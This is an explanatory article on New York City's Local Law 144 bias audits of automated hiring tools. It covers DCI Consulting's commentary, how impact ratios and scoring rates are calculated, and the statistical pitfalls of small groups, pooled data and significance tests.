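# Eric Dunleavy and DCI Consulting on New York City's Bias Audits of Hiring Tools

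## Dunleavy, DCI and the law New York passed in 2021

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use an AEDT for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year (a "bias audit") and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. Programs that rank resumes, score interview answers or grade online assessments can count as AEDTs, depending on how much the employer relies on their output.

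Eric Dunleavy is an industrial-organizational psychologist who specializes in how employers select people and how to tell whether a selection method disadvantages some groups. He runs the division of DCI Consulting Group that carries out bias audits. DCI staff have commented on Local Law 144 since March 2022, but most of their posts are credited to his colleagues, especially Dave Schmidt and Bre Timko. The sources for Dunleavy's own views are the works he has written, edited or presented himself.

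### The arithmetic of adverse impact

The audit uses a calculation from federal employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the employer intended. The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates whom the tool moves forward or assigns to a given class, such as "recommended". The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

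Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold, but if the tool had passed 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is low enough to suggest adverse impact.

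Because a single candidate can change the result, analysts usually also ask whether the gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5% of the time. In the example, a standard test gives a roughly 15% probability of a gap of ten points or more if the tool passed men and women at the same underlying rate, so the gap is not significant. The impact ratio measures only the size of the gap, so with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same two selection rates it is still 0.80, but the probability drops below one in 100,000.

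Practitioners have not settled on one of these measures. A writer for IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, defines adverse impact as "practical or significant differences in selection rate." The writer calls measuring it a technology rather than a science, because it is guided more by federal guidelines and court decisions than by strict statistical principle.

Even a gap that meets all of these tests does not prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can respond with validation, evidence that the selection procedure measures or predicts something the job requires. For instance, a company that scores applicants on a typing test might show that people with higher scores make fewer errors at work.

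Both the four-fifths rule and the usual federal framework for validation come from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, and the federal government is now withdrawing its support from them. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In its view, a disparity should lead to liability only when it gives strong reason to infer intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines.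 New York's audit requirement does not depend on the guidelines, because the city statute never cites them.

### Dunleavy's work on selection and discrimination

Dunleavy earned his doctorate at the University of Houston and joined DCI in 2007, after doing research on selection for medical, educational and federal clients. His staff profile, DCI Consulting's *Eric Dunleavy, Ph.D*, lists him as Vice President of Employment and Litigation Services, leading a group of psychologists and labor economists. He has served as a consulting or testifying expert on hiring, promotion and pay under several discrimination laws, including Title VII. According to the profile, his most recent work focuses on bias audits of automated tools.

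His main scholarly contribution to the subject is *Adverse Impact Analysis* (Morris and Dunleavy, 2017), a 400-page handbook he edited with Scott Morris, a psychologist at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its 18 chapters cover data, statistics and legal risk. Dunleavy co-wrote four of them, including one with Fred Oswald and Amy Shaw on practical significance, or whether a gap is large enough to matter, and one with Morris and Mirinae Lee on combining results from many separate hiring events. Kevin Murphy and Rick Jacobs contributed a chapter on why different indices of adverse impact lead to different conclusions, as in the example of the 200 and the 2,000 applicants. The book presents more than the employer's side, with chapters by a plaintiffs' lawyer and a writer giving the view from an enforcement agency, as well as by defense lawyers.

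The year before, on October 13, 2016, Dunleavy had testified at an EEOC meeting on "big data" in the workplace on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers. In *Written Testimony of Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD*, Dunleavy (2016) argued that an algorithm that informs high-stakes employment decisions seems no different in that respect from a traditional selection procedure, and that the existing legal test fits it. The test has three steps. An investigator first asks whether the tool has substantial adverse impact on a protected group. If it does, the employer must show through validation that the tool is job-related. The last step is to ask whether the employer could have used an equally valid tool with less adverse impact. New York's lawmakers later made only the first step a yearly requirement, and much of DCI's commentary from 2023 on concerns the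 difference between that step and the whole test.

In his testimony, Dunleavy granted that computer scoring might reduce intentional discrimination by taking human discretion out of the decision. But people still choose which information goes into the algorithm, which work outcome it should predict, which method combines the inputs, and whether anyone checks the results for adverse impact. He also warned that it may be hard to identify what a complex model measures, and that some algorithms change so often that an analyst may struggle to isolate a fixed procedure to test. Such changes are a problem for a yearly audit, because the developer may have altered the tool since the data were collected.

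Five years before New York created a legal demand for audits, Dunleavy told the commission that he had seen little empirical research on the validity or adverse impact of big data tools. Some employers he had worked with validated their tools and adopted them, while others looked into the same questions and decided against adopting them. He also said he had "no vested interest in whether employers use big data tools".

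Also in 2016, Dunleavy became one of eleven psychologists on the committee that revised the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology issues the *Principles* as the profession's own standard for building and validating selection methods. He later joined a society task force that discussed AI-based assessments with the EEOC and the federal office that oversees government contractors.

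In 2022 Dunleavy sat on a technical advisory committee on AI in employment decisions convened by the Institute for Workplace Equality, where he is on the faculty. Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the EEOC, led the committee, which had 40 expert members, according to Berkshire Associates' *New AI Report Issued with Input from Leaders at Berkshire and ResEcon*. Kermit Olson of DCI wrote, in a post that also ran on the legal news site JD Supra, that the members included data scientists, psychologists, tool vendors, employers, former officials, and lawyers for both employers and workers. The committee's report covered how the Uniform Guidelines apply to AI tools and which statistical methods are suitable for measuring adverse impact, as well as transparency, data collection, and the uses of AI in hiring. Because the membership was so mixed, the report is poor evidence of what Dunleavy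 himself thinks on any one point.

### What the statute demands

The city council passed the law on November 10, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned on December 13. It took effect on January 1, 2023. The four-page text, New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021), defines an AEDT in two parts. The software must use artificial intelligence, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling to produce a simple output such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law exempts spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters, among other tools. Its duties cover screening as well as final decisions, so a tool that only removes applicants in the first round can still need an audit.

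An employer or employment agency has to do three things before it uses an AEDT in the city:

- It must have an independent auditor's bias audit of the tool that is no more than one year old.
- It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, together with the tool's "distribution date", which the city has since explained as the date on which the employer began using it.
- It must tell candidates and employees who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use an AEDT and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

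The notice must also allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. However, the city's first draft rules stated that nothing obliges an employer to provide an alternative process, as Schmidt and Hendrick (2022) noted in DCI's post *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool*. A candidate can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. If the employer's website does not already give this information, the employer has 30 days to answer.

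Under the statute, the penalty for a first violation is up to $500, as it is for each further violation on the same day. For each subsequent violation, the penalty is between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses a tool in violation of the law counts as a separate violation, as does a failure to give a candidate any of the required notices. DCI Consulting's guide, *New York City Local Law 144*, mentions only penalties of "up to $500 for each violation", which leaves out the higher band. If an employer used an unaudited tool for 30 days, and each day after the first counted as a subsequent violation, it would face between $14,500 and $44,000 for the missing audit. Under the guide's figure, the maximum would be $15,000.

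All of these penalties are for a missing audit, summary or notice, not for a bad result. The council set no passing score, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the rules and enforces the law, confirmed in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action on the results. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.50 for women complies with Local Law 144 once it publishes that figure and gives its notices. It may still be liable under other laws. The statute preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, to which DCWP refers discrimination complaints.

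The employer is responsible, even where a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit. The council described the audit's content in a single sentence, which requires at least a test of the tool's disparate impact on the groups that employers report to the federal government on a form called the EEO-1. Those groups are defined by sex and by race or ethnicity, so the required test does not cover age or disability. The statute contains no formula, and DCWP (2023) set the method of calculation in rules adopted in April 2023. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, which would leave the city's definition tied to a reporting duty that no longer exists.

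### DCI as commentator and auditor

DCI's first post on the law, "The NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Bill", appeared on March 28, 2022. It has no listed author and opens with the statutory definition of an AEDT. Schmidt and his colleague Sara Hendrick wrote about the draft rules on October 19 of that year, while the city was still taking comments on what a bias audit had to contain. By then the firm had a stake in the outcome, since it was, in their words, "an independent auditor conducting bias audits related to this law".

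The firm therefore comments on a market in which it sells. On its service page, DCI Consulting's *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, it offers to help work out which laws apply to a client and design the analysis, and to serve as the independent auditor. DCI says it has been doing audits and expert reviews of selection methods for more than 20 years, since well before the New York law. Some of its sales copy also appears in its commentary. The service page says "On the surface, a bias audit may appear straightforward" before turning to the complexities, and the same passage appears almost word for word in DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, a 2024 article on how to choose an auditor.

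In that article the firm argued that industrial-organizational psychologists are particularly well suited to the work, and that deep knowledge of AI or machine learning has "no meaningful relevance to NYC bias audits". The claim is reasonable for the arithmetic, since an auditor can count who passed and divide one rate by another without knowing how the model works. The argument also steers clients away from auditors with a computer science background and toward the kind of specialist DCI employs. Similarly, a warning that the audit is harder than it looks can be correct and still bring in business, so DCI's claims about the law are best checked against the statute, the rules and the published audits.

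None of this disqualifies DCI under the city's independence standard. DCWP excludes auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The standard does not cover an auditor's qualifications or public opinions about the law. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors and the law does not require expertise, so employers must judge for themselves what firms like DCI tell them about the skills an audit needs.

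## 2022 to 2023: how the rules defined the calculation

The city council left DCWP to decide how an auditor should test for disparate impact. The agency published a first draft of its rules on September 23, 2022, a second on December 23, and the final version on April 6, 2023. It moved the first hearing from October 24 to November 4 because so many people wanted to take part, according to LexBlog's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022). It also postponed enforcement twice, from January 1 to April 15, 2023, and then to July 5. DCI Consulting's *Updated Rules Issued for New York City's Local Law 144* (2023) reports that the first draft drew almost 180 pages of written comments and 90 minutes of testimony. The second drew 175 pages and 40 minutes, DCI reported in an April post on JD Supra.

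### The first draft: selection rates and average scores

DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) contained two formulas. One was the usual impact ratio based on selection rates, for tools that pass or reject candidates or sort them into classes. In the city's example, a resume screener selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, the highest rate of any group. It selects 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0%, so their impact ratio is 0.81.

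If a tool sorts candidates into several classes, the auditor repeats the calculation for each class. A low ratio is harder to interpret for these tools. For instance, a tool that assigns candidates to "leadership styles" might place fewer women than men in one style without disadvantaging the women.

DCWP kept this formula in the final rules and described it as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines.

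The other formula was for tools that only give a score. The auditor would divide each group's average score by the highest group average. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Hispanic women average 47 against 86 for white men, a ratio of 0.55. But this ratio depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 60 and 80, the ratio is 0.75. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the averages become 160 and 180 and the ratio rises to 0.89, although the candidates' ranking hasn't changed.

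In their October post, Schmidt and Hendrick found "some inconsistencies and some new concepts" in the two examples but did not list them. Both tables divided candidates by sex and race at once, with no line for all women or for all Black candidates, so it was unclear whether an auditor also had to calculate ratios for those groups.

Fred Oswald, Dunleavy's co-author on practical significance, submitted a comment on the day the draft came out, which DCWP posted online. He referred the city to their chapter and to a free calculator for other measures of adverse impact. He warned that the four-fifths rule is easier to violate when few people pass. If a tool selects 1.5% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold even though the gap is half a percentage point. Rates of 76% and 95% give a ratio of 0.80, which meets the threshold despite a gap of 19 points.

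### The second draft: the scoring rate

In its second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), DCWP replaced average scores with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In the revised "culture fit" example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. Adding 100 points to every score would no longer change the ratios.

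DCI described the new formula in January without criticizing it. The firm noted that the ratio for classifying tools had not changed and matched the Uniform Guidelines. It also correctly expected one more revision.

The scoring rate can mislead because few employers hire or interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33, but the published figure would still be 1.0.

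Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144* while the second draft was under discussion. They worked at Holistic AI, a London company that sells services for complying with the law. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average and median scores, but one group's scores are more spread out. Both of the city's formulas give a ratio of 1.0. With an average of 50 and standard deviations of 6 and 14, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second would score above 60, so an employer with a cut-off of 60 would select the first group at about a fifth of the second group's rate.

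They also analyzed data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. For each model they calculated the ratios by sex and by ethnicity, first at the median and then at the actual cut-off. In four of the 20 comparisons, the two methods put at least one group on opposite sides of 0.80. In three of those four, the median made the tool look better than it was. With one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. In another of the three, the difference was small, with Black candidates at 0.800 and 0.786. In the fourth case, the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off.

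So using the median usually led to the same result as using the company's own cut-off. But a cut-off in the middle of the scale is fairly likely to agree with the median, and an employer that takes only the top few percent could see much larger differences.

Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements that take every possible cut-off into account. One is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which a group's ratio is at least 0.80. Unless the auditor adjusts the weights, a cut-off that rejects 5% of candidates counts as much as one that rejects 95%, which makes little sense for a job with hundreds of applicants. The researchers recommended treating the tool as pass or fail where the employer has a fixed cut-off.

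DCWP kept the median. It also left open whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing. So if an employer applies its own cut-off to a vendor's scores, it is unclear whether the auditor must test the effect of that cut-off.

### Fourteen combinations of sex and race

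The second draft also settled which groups to compare. An auditor must calculate separate sets of ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the intersectional categories, which combine the two. The federal form has seven race or ethnicity categories: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian, Native American (which includes Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (which includes Native Hawaiians), and more than one race. With two sexes, that makes 14 intersectional categories.

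The Uniform Guidelines do not require the third set. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the official commentary on the guidelines, the federal agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. They still required employers to keep records on subgroups, and warned that if an employer appeared to exclude a subgroup, that might suggest discrimination.

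Their assumption can fail. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so every ratio by sex or race is 1.0, but white women and Black men each have an intersectional ratio of 0.67. The city's "culture fit" example shows a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian candidates but only 0.33 for Asian women.

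The extra detail makes the groups smaller. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audited hiring models, told DCWP in October 2022 that some intersectional groups in its work had so few people that the results were misleading. She argued that publishing them could imply discrimination without real evidence of it. Some groups had no members, and vendors often filled such gaps with synthetic data or global datasets that might not resemble the actual candidates.

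### The 2% rule

DCWP responded in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, which lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate. In its FAQ of June 29, 2023, DCWP added that the calculations must include every other category.

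The 2% threshold is a share of the data, but the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the number of people it is based on. Four people in a sample of 150 are 2.7% of the data, so the auditor cannot exclude their ratio. Suppose the tool selects half of the main group, and each of the four also has a 50% chance of selection. The table shows what an auditor could find.

| Selected out of four | Their selection rate | Their impact ratio | Main group's impact ratio | Probability |
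|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6% |

A tool that treats both groups alike would produce a ratio below 0.80 for one of them about 62% of the time. If it selects three people from the group of four, that group becomes the comparison group for everyone else, and the one extra selection lowers the main group's ratio to 0.67.

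The rule also lets an auditor exclude groups that are large enough to analyze. In a pool of 200,000 candidates, a group of 3,000 is 1.5% of the data, so an auditor may leave out its ratio. But with 3,000 people, chance would usually move a selection rate of 50% by less than two percentage points in either direction. The summary would still include the group's rate, and a reader could work out the ratio from it.

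DCWP's example has the small-number problem. The final version of the "culture fit" tables covers 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and four women. Each group is 2.4% of the data, too large a share to exclude under the rules. Three of the four men scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate in the table, 75%. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, in place of someone from another group, the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. In its April post on JD Supra, DCI pointed to these groups of four and advised readers to be cautious about rates and ratios from very small samples.

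DCI has also complained that the 2% exclusion is the only safeguard the rules allow. This is largely right for the ratios themselves, because auditors have no other ground for omitting one. However, the DCWP FAQ lets auditors add explanations of the data or calculations, so a summary can warn readers that a ratio is based on four people.

Holistic AI discussed two other ways of handling small groups. An auditor could merge Native Hawaiian and Native American candidates into an "Other" category, but the merged group might still be too small, and a problem affecting only one of the two original groups would be harder to find. The auditor could instead calculate every ratio and mark the unreliable ones with an asterisk, which the company thought fitted the rules better. The FAQ supports that view, because it has no provision for merging categories of 2% or more.

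Another change in April makes small groups easier to spot. Employers must now publish the number of applicants in every category, which the second draft did not require. Readers can also use these counts to check the arithmetic. In the city's final resume-screening example, the race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, while the intersectional table lists 395, with 172 selected. The ratio for Hispanic candidates is 0.97 in the first table but would be 0.84 using the second table's counts.

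### How federal agencies handle small numbers

The 2% figure has a federal precedent. Under the EEOC commentary, employers should check each group yearly if it makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of their relevant workforce. For hiring, they should also check groups that make up more than 2% of applicants. A group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force but less than 2% of applicants can therefore be too small for a New York audit and still large enough for the federal test.

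Federal agencies have a second safeguard, which New York did not adopt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The agencies can then consider the same procedure's results over a longer period or elsewhere.

In the commentary's example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. When one different choice would reverse the result like this, as it usually would for a ratio based on four people, the agencies generally consider it inappropriate to demand validation or take enforcement action.

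New York's version has lower stakes in one respect, because a bad ratio triggers no penalty or demand for validation, but the employer has to publish the ratio, usually for readers who have never heard of the federal exception. That exception is also losing its official standing. After the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, the federal personnel office, OPM (2026), removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The statistical reason for caution is the same whether or not the guidelines remain in force.

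### Missing answers and missing data

Many candidates do not state their sex or race. The final rules require the auditor to leave them out of the ratios and report how many there were. The city's examples exclude 250 such people from the sex table, which covers 2,571, and 15 from the "culture fit" tables, which cover 168. That is 8% to 9% of everyone assessed. DCI told employers in April to include the number of excluded candidates in their published results.

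In the June FAQ, DCWP prohibited auditors from guessing missing demographic data, either by statistical imputation or with software that infers a person's race or sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that candidates who do not answer are therefore left out of the ratios, even if the hiring tool itself infers their race or sex. O'Sullivan had warned the city about such methods the previous October. A common one estimates race from surname and neighborhood, and she doubted that it would work in New York, where there may be as many Black John Smiths as white ones in the same zip code. She thought audits should use only information that candidates volunteered, although she expected few to respond to surveys.

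Leaving people out can still distort the result if those who skip the question fare differently from those who answer. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.70. If 20 of the women who failed had not stated their sex, the auditor would see 35 passes among 80 women, and the ratio would be 0.88. The 20 women would appear only in the count of unknowns.

An employer that never asks about sex or race has no historical data an auditor can use. The rules require historical data unless there is too little for a "statistically significant bias audit", in which case they allow test data. In DCWP's examples, an employment agency with only six months of results may use test data, but an employer with three years of statistically significant data may not. An employer may also rely on other employers' historical data under certain conditions.

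The rules give no working definition of "test data" or "statistically significant bias audit." They define test data only as data that are not historical, and DCI noted in April that the final rules had not clarified this. The phrase "statistically significant bias audit" is odd because significance normally describes a difference between groups, not an audit. A tool that selected exactly half of 50,000 men and half of 50,000 women would show no significant difference, but nobody would call the data insufficient. DCWP probably meant that the sample should be large enough to reveal any meaningful gap. Applying that standard would require deciding how large a gap is meaningful, and the rules do not provide a threshold.

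The Institute for Workplace Equality, the employer association where Dunleavy is on the faculty, had asked about both terms in January 2023. In a letter included in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the institute asked whether the city would specify how much historical data is sufficient, and whether an auditor could use simulated data when no real data existed. DCWP met audit firms in May, but its slides, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), only repeated the rule.

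DCWP published the FAQ six days before enforcement began on July 5. It confirmed that it had set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, to leave room for "flexibility and development of best practices". It also allowed employers to limit historical data to a particular region or period, and said the audit should explain why. The auditor decides whether the historical data are sufficient. If they are not, no rule prevents using simulated candidates, provided the published summary explains where the data came from.

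## 2023 to 2024: how DCI compared the bias audit with a full discrimination analysis

In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Dunleavy presented slides that listed four pillars of bias audit research: transparency and notice, explainability, job-relatedness, and adverse impact and fairness. The slides also included the three questions in a disparate impact challenge, which he had described to the EEOC in 2016: whether the tool has adverse impact, whether it is job-related, and whether there was a suitable alternative.

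Local Law 144's calculation belongs under the fourth pillar. The law deals with transparency separately, through the published summary and the notice to candidates. It does not require the employer to explain how the tool arrived at anyone's score or to have evidence that the score is related to the job.

The audit partly answers the first of the three questions and doesn't answer the other two. An analyst deciding whether a tool has adverse impact would want to know how large a gap is, whether chance could explain it, whether it appears within individual jobs, and whether it appears at the employer's actual cut-off, which the scoring rate doesn't use.

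Timko and Schmidt had reported a similar view from an EEOC hearing on January 31, 2023. One main point in their summary, JD Supra's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI*, was that a statistical relationship is not enough unless it is job-related and explainable. A model might find, for example, that a company's best salespeople live near the office, but that doesn't show that living nearby helps anyone sell. The panelists also wanted guidance on an employer's duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives, the subject of the third question.

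### Webinars and the role of vendors

DCI's webinars covered the New York law at first and broader legal questions later. In July 2022, Schmidt, Barbara Nett and Don Lustenberger addressed "eleven pressing questions" about the law, according to DCI Consulting's announcement, *Unpacking New York City's Law Regulating Automated Employment Decision Tools*. A year later, DCI Consulting advertised a session by Timko and Amanda Allen on how the EEOC applied the Uniform Guidelines to algorithmic tools. On October 18, 2023, Timko and Sarah Layman covered audit proposals in California, Connecticut, New Jersey and the District of Columbia in a half-hour webinar for employers (DCI Consulting, 2023). Timko and Allen returned to state and local laws in August 2024.

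In February 2024, Dunleavy and Schmidt spoke about vendors at an event that DCI Consulting (2024) opened only to "management attorneys", lawyers who represent employers. According to the announcement, employers have historically been liable for the assessments they use, but vendors now build more of those assessments with AI, and responsibility would become harder to assign. They promised recommendations for employers and vendors on research, audits and use. At the same event, Layman and Jone Papinchock discussed how to validate AI tools under the Uniform Guidelines.

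Under Local Law 144, the employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access.

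An employer can avoid some of this trouble by relying on a vendor-level audit, which pools data from several employers. It is allowed to do so if it hasn't yet used the tool and so has no results of its own, or if its data are part of the pool. But pooling can produce misleading ratios.

### How pooling changes the ratios

In June 2024, as some employers approached their second yearly audit, Timko and Schmidt wrote an article for DCI on choosing an auditor. DCI's blog credits them, but the copy on JD Supra lists only the company as author. The first problem they discussed was aggregation, or combining data from different settings. Citing Dunleavy's chapter with Morris and Lee, they warned that badly structured data can hide a real disparity or make one appear where none exists.

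They gave no figures, but two invented cases show how this happens. In the first, an employer uses the same tool for jobs A and B. In the second, it uses the tool for jobs C and D.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.00 |
| A and B pooled | 90 of 500 (18%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.43 (men) |
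| Job C | 55 of 100 (55%) | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | 0.70 (women) |
| Job D | 120 of 400 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 (women) |
| C and D pooled | 175 of 500 (35%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 1.00 |

The tool treats men and women alike in jobs A and B. Men do badly in the pooled figures only because most of them applied for job B, which accepts a tenth of its applicants. Women fall well below the four-fifths threshold in both jobs C and D, but the pooled ratio is 1.00 because most women applied for the job that is easier to get. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

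One remedy is to calculate the ratios for each job separately. Another is the Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard method for combining separate comparisons. The analyst works out how many women the employer would have selected for each job if men and women had the same selection rate, compares that with the actual number, and adds up the differences across jobs. For jobs A and B the total difference is zero. For jobs C and D the employer selected 175 women, when equal rates would have produced about 195. That shortfall is 3.4 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance variation. Analysts usually treat anything above about two standard errors as statistically significant.

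In a vendor-level audit, pooling employers can have the same effect as pooling jobs, because one employer may interview half of its applicants and another a tenth. The scoring rate has a similar weakness, because the auditor compares every candidate with a single median. If one employer attracts higher-scoring applicants and most of them are women, women will have the higher scoring rate in the pooled data even if neither employer's own applicants show a gap by sex.

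So Timko and Schmidt are right about the danger, but separating the data also creates problems. A job with 150 applicants may have only two or three people in some intersectional categories, so their ratios would mean very little. An auditor could also manipulate the result by choosing how to divide the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules do not require a breakdown by job, so a reader usually can't tell whether a published ratio resembles the first case, the second, or neither.

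### Significance tests on published tables

The city does not require a significance test, but each published table gives the number of people in every category and their selection or scoring rate. Timko and Schmidt pointed out that anyone can use these figures to run such a test, and warned that large, pooled samples will "routinely" produce significant results.

Suppose a vendor's data cover 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 49% of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. At these rates, the gap would be statistically significant in any audit with more than about 19,000 people in each group. A small employer might select 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women. The ratio is much lower, at 0.60, but the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

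A significance test can make a large employer with a trivial gap look worse than a small one with a serious gap. Timko and Schmidt cited two works on this problem: Dunleavy's chapter with Oswald and Shaw on practical significance, and a 2013 article by Rick Jacobs, Kevin Murphy and Jay Silva, subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". Still, a ratio of 0.98 isn't necessarily trivial. If the tool in the large example had selected the same total number of people at equal rates, 250 more women would have moved forward.

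The law's choice of comparison group creates a second difficulty. An auditor divides every group's rate by the highest group's rate, and nobody knows which group will have the highest rate until the results are in. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that analysts have historically chosen the groups before looking at the data, and that the New York method throws the test's statistical validity "out the window".

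If a tool gives seven racial or ethnic groups of 100 people each the same 50% chance of selection, the highest group's rate will average about 57% and the lowest group's about 43% by luck alone, a ratio of roughly 0.76. An ordinary significance test on those two groups will then show a significant difference more than 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. An analyst can correct for this, but a journalist or lawyer reading a published table may not know to do so.

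Timko and Schmidt also expected a legal problem for employers. Other laws also call for adverse impact analyses, and an employer that has published pooled results in New York may find it difficult to object when an opponent pools data the same way. But the employer can reply with results by job, if it has them. The published summary usually doesn't include results by job, and without them the opponent can't use it to run a Mantel-Haenszel test.

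DCI presented this exposure to lawsuits as an unintended consequence of the audits. But the council expressly preserved candidates' right to sue, so it is very unlikely to have meant to keep the audits out of court. The exposure may be one of the few practical benefits of the audits for a rejected candidate. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said an audit report could support a civil suit or action by a regulator. Another doubted that an injured candidate could ever meet the burden of proof in a complaint to DCWP.

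The audits also create pressure to meet a standard that the law never set. Nine of the interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address to satisfy clients. The employer with 20 men and 20 women would have to worry about a ratio that may be due to chance, while the employer in the pooled case of jobs C and D would have nothing to fix.

### Whether the tool measures anything useful

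The second of Dunleavy's three questions, whether the tool is job-related, has no counterpart in the New York audit. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has adverse impact is expected to validate it, and the guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related evidence shows that people with better scores do better at work. A vendor might score 300 call-center agents and compare the scores with their later performance ratings.
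- Content evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for the job.

The guidelines rule out content evidence for traits such as personality and leadership, so a "culture fit" score like the one in the city's example would need one of the other two kinds of evidence. Under the guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking candidates, which many automated tools do.

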